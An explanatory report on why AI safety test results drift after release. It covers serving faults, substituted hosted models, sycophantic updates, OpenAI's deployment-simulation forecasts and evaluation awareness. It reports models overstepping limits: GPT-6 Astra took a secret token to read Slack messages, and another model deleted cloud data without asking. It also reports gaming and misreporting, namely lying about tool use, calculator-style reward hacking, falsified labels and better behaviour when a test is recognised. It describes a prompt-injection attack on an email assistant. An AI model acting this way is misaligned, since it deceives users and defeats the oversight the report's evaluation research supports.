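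Repeating a benchmark would have been a poor way to find these faults. At the early misrouting rate, about eight questions in a 1,000-question test would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all eight answers had changed from right to wrong, the score would have fallen by only 0.8 points. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Where the test was run also mattered, because misrouting never exceeded 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

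Anthropic took weeks to connect the complaints to their causes, even though it ran the affected servers. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the misrouting from 5 August to 4 September, and the company opened the public incident only in early September. Privacy rules limited its engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. A deployer would have seen odd answers without being told that anything had changed.

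### One model name, many hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model and sell access to it. Customers may assume they are all buying access to the same model.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi K2 models, tested this assumption in November 2025 by sending 4,000 requests to each of several hosts. The test concerned tool calls, the structured messages a model writes to make other software do something, such as look up a file. A tool call fails if its format is wrong. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives these results for one version of the model:

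| Host | Tool calls | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% |
| Baseten | 1,243 | 72% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% |

Moonshot sells the official service, so it benefits if rivals look unreliable. But several rivals had perfect scores for format, and Moonshot published its testing program and half its test data. Tool calling was also "broken" in a first attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source program for running models, according to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*.

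A host could get a perfect format score and still behave differently from the original. Groq's copy of the model wrote valid tool calls, but it often called a tool when the official version did not, or the reverse. It scored 70 percent for matching the official version on when to call a tool, below the 80 percent that Moonshot considers acceptable.

Some of the differences came from simple errors, such as outdated software or the wrong randomness settings. Moonshot AI also admits that its own service corrects the labels on earlier tool calls before the model reads them, so part of the official result comes from software that is not in the published weights. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which Moonshot released with a newer model in 2026, reports that differences between hosts are widespread.

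#### Rounding the weights

Hosts can also save memory and money by storing each weight with fewer digits, a practice called quantization. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. The six that used a lower-precision version scored on average 9 points below the full-precision services on a hard mathematics exam. Quick tests of general knowledge showed no gap. In the detailed results, exam scores across all 19 services ranged from 41.5 to 51 percent, a gap of 9.5 points, although the gap is given as 12.5 in the paper's summary. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes surprising differences between providers in a separate test of the same model by the company Artificial Analysis.

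More rounding does not always change a model's behaviour more. *HindsightBench* (2026) ran a behavioural audit on the same weights at three levels of precision, with the 8-bit version as the reference. The 4-bit version's results were close to the reference on every measure, but the 16-bit version, which involved the least rounding, failed the study's stability check on one measure. An audit finding for one version may therefore not apply to another, even if the other stores its weights more precisely.

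#### Faults that short tests miss

A host may run a good copy of the model most of the time and a poor one occasionally. Suppose 5 percent of requests, chosen at random, go to the poor copy. An exam question that takes one request has a 5 percent chance of reaching it, while a coding task that takes 40 requests has about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of reaching it at least once.

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models by having them write long passages and using a trusted copy to measure how surprising each passage was. Large deviations from the trusted copy had little detectable relationship with scores on a science exam. But for hosts with extreme deviations, success on computer-terminal tasks declined as the tasks required more use of the model. Seven versions are too few to show that the deviations caused this decline, and the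 paper presents that only as a possible explanation. Still, repeating the exam would have been the wrong check for someone who planned to use the model as an agent.

In some cases the host may not be running the named model at all. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers that offer well-known models, often to people in countries where the developers do not sell access. They identified 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They also tested 24 model connections from three services to see whether the answers matched the named model's characteristic pattern. Eleven connections failed, and another three deviated substantially. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 percent of questions correctly on a medical exam through the official service, but only about 37 percent through the resellers.

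Failing this check suggests that the model was substituted but does not prove it. Some resellers' versions had almost twice the official harmfulness score, while others scored below it. A published safety finding about a well-known model could therefore describe a different model.

Deployers often can't see these changes. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government platform where people compare chatbots. Its operators tried to avoid heavily rounded models, but they could not always find out what precision a host was using. A dishonest host could also recognise an auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model. According to Wu and colleagues, no fixed list of public questions can rule this out.

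### New weights under the old name

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update changed the model's weights but kept its name. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the harm and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

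OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. In post-training, the company rewards answers according to several signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Changes to memory and to the freshness of the data may have added to the effect. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

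OpenAI did repeat its tests on the changed model. The results generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Its release process had no test for flattery, so running the same tests more often would not have caught the change.

OpenAI did not proactively tell users about the new weights, and its release notes gave little detail. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, so an audit report that named only "GPT-4o" would not have identified which version was tested.

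#### Fine-tuning by customers

Customers can change the weights as well. A company might fine-tune a model on its own support conversations so that the model sounds like the company's staff. But the company can't limit the change to tone, because the model's tone, knowledge and refusals all depend on the same weights.

Rerunning the benchmark would have missed most of the harm in the experiment with warm, empathetic models that Bengio and colleagues cite. A test of medical advice or conspiracy theories would have been more useful, but only if someone had thought to include it.

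The customer knows which examples it used for fine-tuning, but may not know how they changed the model. The developer can also test the result if the fine-tuning runs on its servers, but it may never learn that the new version exists if the customer has downloaded the weights.

#### Learning during use

Some researchers want models that keep adjusting their weights as they talk to people. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. It refuses to help with an attack on a computer system, and the user replies that she is a security professional with a legitimate reason. Such claims are often true. Over thousands of these conversations, the assistant learns that giving in usually satisfies people, so it begins to refuse less often, even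 though nobody has attacked it or decided to make it more permissive.

This is still a prediction. According to the essay, published in January 2026, such learning had not yet arrived at scale in frontier models. If it does, the comparison with chlorine will become closer, because a test result will lose its value gradually. But the loss would depend on what the model had learned from its users, not just on how many days had passed. A repeat test would describe the model only on the day of the test, and the model might also learn from it.

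### Tools, data and permissions

A model with a search tool also reads whatever the tool finds. A week after the MechaHitler incident, xAI reported a related problem with a new model, Grok 4, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", which led to what xAI called undesirable results. When users asked what it thought about something, it sometimes searched for the views of Elon Musk, xAI's founder, and tried to match them.

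The meme came from the bot's earlier failure. A tester who asked for Grok's surname might have found the problem at once in mid-July, but could not have found it in June because the offending pages did not exist yet. The answer could change with the web, even if neither the developer nor any deployer changed anything. xAI could see the searches in its own product, but a company that adds web search to someone else's model has to look for such problems itself.

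Permissions can turn a bad answer into a bad action. Suppose an AI office assistant can read a worker's email and draft replies. An attacker sends a message containing hidden instructions to forward the company's invoices, and the model follows them. If it can only write drafts, the worker can delete the draft, but if it can also send email, it has already leaked the invoices. The weights and the attack are the same in both cases. A test in which the model can only produce text might measure how often it follows such instructions, but not what the deployer has allowed it to do, which the deployer is in the best position to know.

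### Long conversations and memory

Many safety tests consist of one request and one answer, but in a long conversation a user may reveal a harmful aim in pieces, none of which looks dangerous alone.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared these situations using 520 harmful requests. In one version, the full request appeared somewhere in the text the model read. In the other, the model had to work out the request by combining fragments. The study also varied the length of the surrounding text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). The figures below are average safety ratios, which measure how reliably the models avoided fulfilling the requests.

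| Length of surrounding text | Request stated in full | Request split into fragments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

Splitting the request had a much larger effect than adding text. It led to a 45-point drop even with no surrounding text, while the first 16,000 tokens of added text led to a further drop of 12 points and the next 48,000 to a drop of only one more. The experiment supports a narrower claim than "safeguards wear out in long chats". It used long documents rather than real conversations with many turns, so it doesn't show how a model responds to hours of pleading or emotional pressure. But users in real conversations have plenty of opportunity to spread a request over many messages.

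Repeating a test with complete requests would produce a reassuring score of 95 percent or more. Only someone with access to the whole conversation could notice the pattern. That may be the developer, the deployer or both, depending on who stores the logs.

Memory carries the same problem from one conversation to the next. A chatbot that stores facts about a user adds them to the input x the next time that person writes, so two people can ask the same question and get different answers from the same weights. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that memory had made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. A tester with a new account would start with an empty memory and could miss those cases. Stored memories are easier to fix than weights, though, because someone can find the harmful entry and delete it.

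### New kinds of user

Even if a company freezes everything under its control, people may start using the model for new purposes. OpenAI observed in May 2025 that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less a year earlier. It had not made this use a primary focus of its safety work. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

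A change in how people use a model can matter more than a small change in the model itself. Suppose one user in a thousand asks about a personal crisis each week, and the model gives a harmful answer to one in a thousand of those questions. With 500 million users, that is 500 harmful answers a week. If the share of users asking about a crisis rises to one in a hundred, there will be 5,000. The model's error rate has not changed, so repeating the original test would give the same result.

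Teachers who plan lessons with a model use it very differently from software developers (Vadlamani et al.), so an average over all users may describe neither group well. The developer of a popular chatbot can measure how its use is shifting, and a deployer can do the same for its own customers, but the developer of a downloaded model may have no information about how its use is shifting.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

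If so much can change after the test, it may be a mistake to call a model safe at all. *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, defends this position, describing safety as "a relationship between a system and the messy world it runs in" and calling the opposing view the factory-gate fallacy. An attacker who takes over an AI agent needs one with real permissions, and an agent has those only after somebody has deployed it. A model that is harmless when it suggests film titles may be dangerous when it decides which patients a hospital treats first.

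The essay also draws on nine older industries, including aviation, banking and medicine. Airlines must have their own safety staff, even though they don't build the planes. Since 2011, US banking regulators have expected banks to manage the risk of the financial models they use, including those they buy. Yet the essay cites figures that 70 percent of banking firms use AI agents in some way, while fewer than 12 percent describe their AI governance as well defined and resourced.

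These examples are good evidence for putting competent people where a product is used, and European law already gives deployers of high-risk AI some duties of their own. The examples are weaker evidence about where a danger originates. A hospital may be the first to notice that a drug damages the liver, but the cause may still be the drug itself, in which case the same danger exists at every other hospital that uses it.

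Some dangers of AI are also present in the model wherever it is used. If a model has learned how to make a biological weapon, that knowledge is in its weights. A deployer can add a filter, but anyone who steals or downloads the weights gets the model without it. The prompt change in the GPT-4o case reduced much of the harm, yet OpenAI still replaced the model. According to the Oxford initiative, an evaluation of a frozen model's ability to help with biological weapons remains valid until the next version. Even the cybersecurity essay accepts that some safety work, such as studying a model's internal mechanisms, is hard to do outside the laboratories that build the models.

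The two positions conflict less if we separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. US water utilities test for arsenic where water enters the distribution system and for lead at the tap. Dangerous knowledge is more like arsenic, while flattery, refusals and careful tool use are more like lead. The developer's training still affects these tendencies, just as the utility's water chemistry affects how much lead dissolves.

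The comparison with arsenic works better for a bad result than for a good one. If evaluators find that a model can plan a cyberattack, every deployer should assume that its copy can too, unless there is evidence otherwise. If they find that it can't, the finding holds only for the tools and time they gave it. A deployer who adds a web browser, a terminal and a week of running time has built a system the evaluators did not test.

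## Testing a model on realistic use before release

An evaluator can't test every system people might build on a model, but a company that already runs a popular chatbot has records of how people use it. Before a release, OpenAI takes some of the real conversations people had with an older model and has the new model write the next reply, a method it calls deployment simulation. In the formula y ~ P(y | x; w, s), the inputs x come from real use, the weights w are new, and the settings and software s should match those of the live product as closely as possible.

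Most safety tests end at release, so nobody finds out how well they predicted real behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared this method's forecasts with rates measured after release. They were assessing a method from their own company, OpenAI, but they published its misses in detail.

### The five steps

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete everything after it.
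2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, the researchers grade real conversations with it in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

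Suppose a tenant asked the old model about her deposit, got an answer, and then asked for a letter to her landlord. The simulation keeps both her messages and the old model's answer, and the new model writes the letter. The tenant never sees this letter, so the simulation leaves out anything that would have developed in further exchanges. In early experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

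The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each accounted for about 200,000, and GPT-5.4 for about 700,000. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. They left out temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through the API.

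Leaving out the API matters most for deployers that build on it, because the forecasts describe ordinary ChatGPT use, not a bank's assistant that runs on the same model. But a deployer with its own logs could replay them in the same way before switching to a new model.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies, and when checking for dishonesty it also read the new model's reasoning.

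Both sets of grades came from the same grader, so a good forecast shows that they agree, but not that they are right. If the grader missed half of the harassment both before and after release, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly while the true rate was twice as high.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

OpenAI already tested for disallowed content with deliberately difficult prompts, which were real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some type of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92 percent), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54 percent). Across all the tracked behaviours, including those the difficult prompts don't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of changes of that size 84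 percent of the time.

The two tests can disagree, as they did on help with violent crime. In real use, the rate of such help fell from about 25 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 15.9 with GPT-5.4, the rate the simulation had forecast. On the difficult prompts, GPT-5.4 failed slightly more often than GPT-5.2 (2.9 percent against 2.1), which suggested that the problem was getting worse.

The gap between 92 and 54 percent depends partly on how ties were counted. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of those prompts, so each comparison was a tie, which the researchers counted as wrong. That is reasonable, since extremist content in real use rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but failing to detect a change is different from predicting the wrong direction. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 directions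 right and the difficult prompts got 7. For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, the simulation got 8 of 14 right and the difficult prompts got 9, so neither did much better than chance.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Its median error was 1.5-fold, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a 1.5-fold error means a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much more accurate and some much less.

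| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

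Across 60 such comparisons, forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, copying the previous model's rates would also give a high correlation, because the rates range from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000 and common failures mostly stay common from one model to the next.

#### Assuming that nothing changes

Copying the previous rates turned out to be hard to beat. The researchers had registered a prediction that the simulation would do better than this for GPT-5.4, and the results did not support it. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count:

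score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate and K is the number of bad replies among the N that the researchers graded. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse (p-value 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would conventionally count as support). This result came from a few rows of the table. The simulation gained about as much on lying about tools as it lost on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining gap.

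The simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI stresses the first result because large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to be off by at least 1.5-fold for every behaviour in the first group. The better argument for the simulation is that it can warn of a change, which copying old rates can never do. In this case, it showed that lying about tools was about to triple.

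#### When the researchers made the forecasts

The researchers made some of the published GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, despite the paper's title. They filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model came out, then made the simulation more realistic and filed revised forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the real results the next day, so they could not have adjusted the revised forecasts to fit them. However, the revised forecasts came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model.

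The comparison with the difficult prompts depends on the timing. The March forecasts were better than the difficult prompts for 7 of 9 types of disallowed content, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The April forecasts were better for 8 of 9 (p = 0.006). After seeing the results, the researchers found a mistake that had put the difficult prompts at a disadvantage. With the mistake corrected, the simulation was better for 6 of 9 (p = 0.047), but they caution against treating this last result as confirmation. They also corrected a copying error that had given the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the simulation look better than it was.

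The evidence that the simulation predicts better than difficult prompts is therefore encouraging but thin.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. A user could easily believe that the answer came from a web source. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

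When the researchers ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which was not yet on anyone's list. The audit did not need an example in the old conversations, because GPT-5.1 wrote the new replies. But the researchers ran this audit long after the release, and calculator hacking was the only significant new misbehaviour that they knew of in the period, so the evidence that the audit can find new misbehaviour comes from one fairly common failure. Much rarer failures might not appear even in a million conversations.

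*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another way to find unlisted failures, in which a model studies how users respond to what the chatbot did. This method needs real users, so it works only after release.

The simulation badly underestimated how common calculator hacking would be. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a manager relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it roughly tripled.

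#### Why the test environment caused the largest errors

To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the test environment, after its release. They could then split each error into two parts:

R / F = (R / T) × (T / F)

F is the forecast, the rate when GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations. T is the rate when GPT-5.4 continued its own conversations in the same test environment, and R is the rate in real use. R and T involve the same model and similar conversations, so any difference between them must come mainly from the environment. T and F differ only in whose conversations the model continued. If F were 10, T 12 and R 36, the environment would account for a threefold error and the older conversations for a 1.2-fold one.

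The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main reason was that they generated the test replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since corrected. Although they tested the right weights on real conversations, the forecast for one behaviour was off by a factor of 21. This strongly supports treating the serving software as part of what an evaluator tests.

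Differences between old and new conversations mattered less, but they could matter more if a new feature changed how people use ChatGPT. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more over the weeks that one model was in use than between successive models. Both the users and OpenAI's system prompts changed during those weeks. The researchers now think it may be better to replay only the most recent conversations. OpenAI similarly cautioned that its estimates for GPT-5.5 reflect a particular point in time.

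Improving the simulation can also make it harder to check. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it acknowledged that it had changed its procedure too much since forecasting GPT-5.5's behaviour to compare those forecasts fairly with real use. Instead, it had GPT-5.5 continue its own real conversations, which isolates the error caused by the environment. The median error was 1.5-fold.

### Simulating the tools

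A realistic test environment is much harder to build when the model uses tools. An AI agent that repairs software may make hundreds of tool calls, and the results depend on the state of files, servers and websites at the time of each call. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another model stand in for the tools. It read each command and wrote what the tool would probably have returned. To see whether the results looked real, they showed a judge, also an AI model, two endings to the same session, one real and one simulated. In the basic version, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the stand-in more to work with:

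- the results from the original session
- a working copy of the code as it was at the time
- a database of past commands and their results
- read-only access to network services

With all four, the judge chose the simulated ending 49.5 percent of the time, almost exactly what guessing would produce. The test drew on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use.

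Later results were a little less convincing. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated sessions passed as real in 42 percent of comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The original session is also a less useful guide when the new model takes a different path from the old one, and a tester may most need to see those sessions.

The method has nevertheless correctly predicted a problem with agents. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model.

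OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 simulated internal coding tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI treats these figures as evidence about use by its own staff, not as a direct measure of safety among customers.

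### Whether a model can recognise a test

Replaying real conversations should also make a test harder for a model to recognise. To measure evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues collected transcripts of GPT-5.2 in real conversations, simulated ones and conventional tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Other monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, or for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it.

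| Transcripts | Detector labelled it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

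In every group of conventional tests, the detector labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts as tests. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests involved people trying out ChatGPT's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The mathematics row shows why identifying a test when asked needs to be measured separately from thinking about it unprompted. The detector could almost always identify the AIME transcripts as coming from a test, but GPT-5.2 rarely mentioned grading while it worked on the problems.

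Simulated conversations looked as natural as real ones in this study, which used ordinary chats and had GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations. In the later simulation of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of sessions and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original sessions. The comparison is rough because several models produced the original sessions. OpenAI also found almost identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated use. Still, a realistic starting point doesn't guarantee that a more capable model will treat the rest of the session as real.

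Measures based on written reasoning can also miss awareness that a model doesn't write down. The same system card reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. This also affects the grading of misbehaviour, because some kinds of dishonesty are hard to identify without the reasoning.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

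A model can recognise a test and still behave as it usually does, just as a student can do arithmetic the usual way in an exam. So to prove that recognition made the result wrong, researchers need evidence that the model would have acted differently if it had not recognised the test.

Williams and colleagues had a monitor model rate each transcript from 0 to 100 for how much reasoning about grading or oversight had affected the tested model's decisions. The average was 50.5 in the tests for scheming, 72.7 in the tests for reward hacking and 0.05 in simulated conversations. These ratings suggest an effect, but they depend on the monitor's interpretation of the tested model's stated reasons, which may not be the real causes of its decisions.

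Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness and less when they added it. Such a model would look safer in a test it could recognise than it would be in use.

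A model's awareness of being tested can also grow quickly during training. Hobbhahn reported that in one training run it rose from 2 percent in an early version of the model to 20.6 percent in a late one. OpenAI has found that metagaming increased in o3 and newer models during training meant to improve their abilities. In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

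This makes good results harder to interpret. Apollo gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning effort, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6 percent of samples. Because of that rate and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

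Recognizing a test could also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment that appeared to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the task, such as trying to get harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it may have attacked only because it believed nothing was real. That would not be entirely reassuring, because models from other companies have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond their assigned task.

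OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested could explain Astra's good results on the simulated coding tasks. Astra had 53 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57 percent fewer when OpenAI left out every task where either model had expressed awareness. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from awareness that the models put into words.

Water dissolves the same amount of lead from a pipe whether it is going into a laboratory bottle or a glass, but an AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Testers can also distort the results of either kind of test by changing the conditions, as officials in Flint did when they told residents to flush their taps the night before sampling. In OpenAI's study, the largest known errors arose because the researchers had tested the model under conditions that differed from normal use. Better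 procedures can correct such errors, but a more capable model may detect a test that its predecessor did not.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

An outside auditor usually can't replay a company's private conversations. A possible substitute is WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free use of the models then behind ChatGPT, and the users agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

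Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in real use, they were right 63.9 percent of the time. This is clearly better than chance, but an auditor relying on it would choose the wrong model in more than a third of comparisons.

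Outside auditors usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Without that reasoning, the average error for dishonest behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

Two of the researchers studied WildChat more closely and with more models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). They found that hiding the reasoning hurt forecasts of concealed uncertainty the most, roughly tripling the error. This makes sense because a grader who reads only a confident answer can't tell that the model had doubts.

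Testing GPT-5.1 on WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model. But for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or about having finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent were only a greeting. They contain little of the long work with tools in which an agent might mislead its user.

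Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that tests for serious misalignment in invented scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on which model was more misaligned in 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

Results from ordinary chats agree surprisingly closely with those from tests designed to provoke deception or sabotage. The WildChat results may reflect a general tendency that also underlies serious misbehaviour. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

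They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge and got almost the same ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. An outside auditor could repeat the test with a judge from another company, since the conversations are public. Checking the forecasts against real use would still require the developer's private data.

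## Calculating what a passed test supports

Even a realistic test can be too small to catch a rare failure. A tester can calculate how rare a failure must be to escape notice, but the answer depends on assumptions about the trials, the grader and the users.

### Three meanings of "guarantee"

A company that guarantees its model's safety could be offering a proof, a statistical bound or a conditional promise.

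A proof covers every case, so mathematicians can prove that a sorting program will put any list in order, including lists nobody has tried. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens each, far too many for anyone to check. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), nobody can in general compute a model's exact chance of giving a harmful answer, so researchers have to use upper and lower limits on it.

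A statistical bound limits how common failures can be in cases like the ones tested. It does not rule out failures, and it has a stated chance of being wrong.

A conditional promise holds only while certain conditions hold. "This assistant cannot send email" is true until somebody gives it permission to send email.

Engineers can combine testing with proof. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers how to show that a program fails at most once in a billion runs. Testing alone would take about three billion clean runs. If a proof covered all but a thousandth of the runs, three million clean runs in the unproven part would be enough. For a chatbot, the difficulty is finding a proof that covers most of its conversations.

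Proofs about single prompts are possible but require a lot of computation. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies that a defence will still detect a harmful prompt after an attacker makes limited changes to it. This took a million samples for each of 50 prompts, and the full set of experiments ran for about two weeks on eight specialised chips. The 99 percent confidence in each certificate applies only to its own prompt. If each certificate had an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all 50 were right would be about 61 percent.

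### A test with no failures

Suppose a model has the same chance p of failing in every conversation, and the conversations are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 percent upper bound, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

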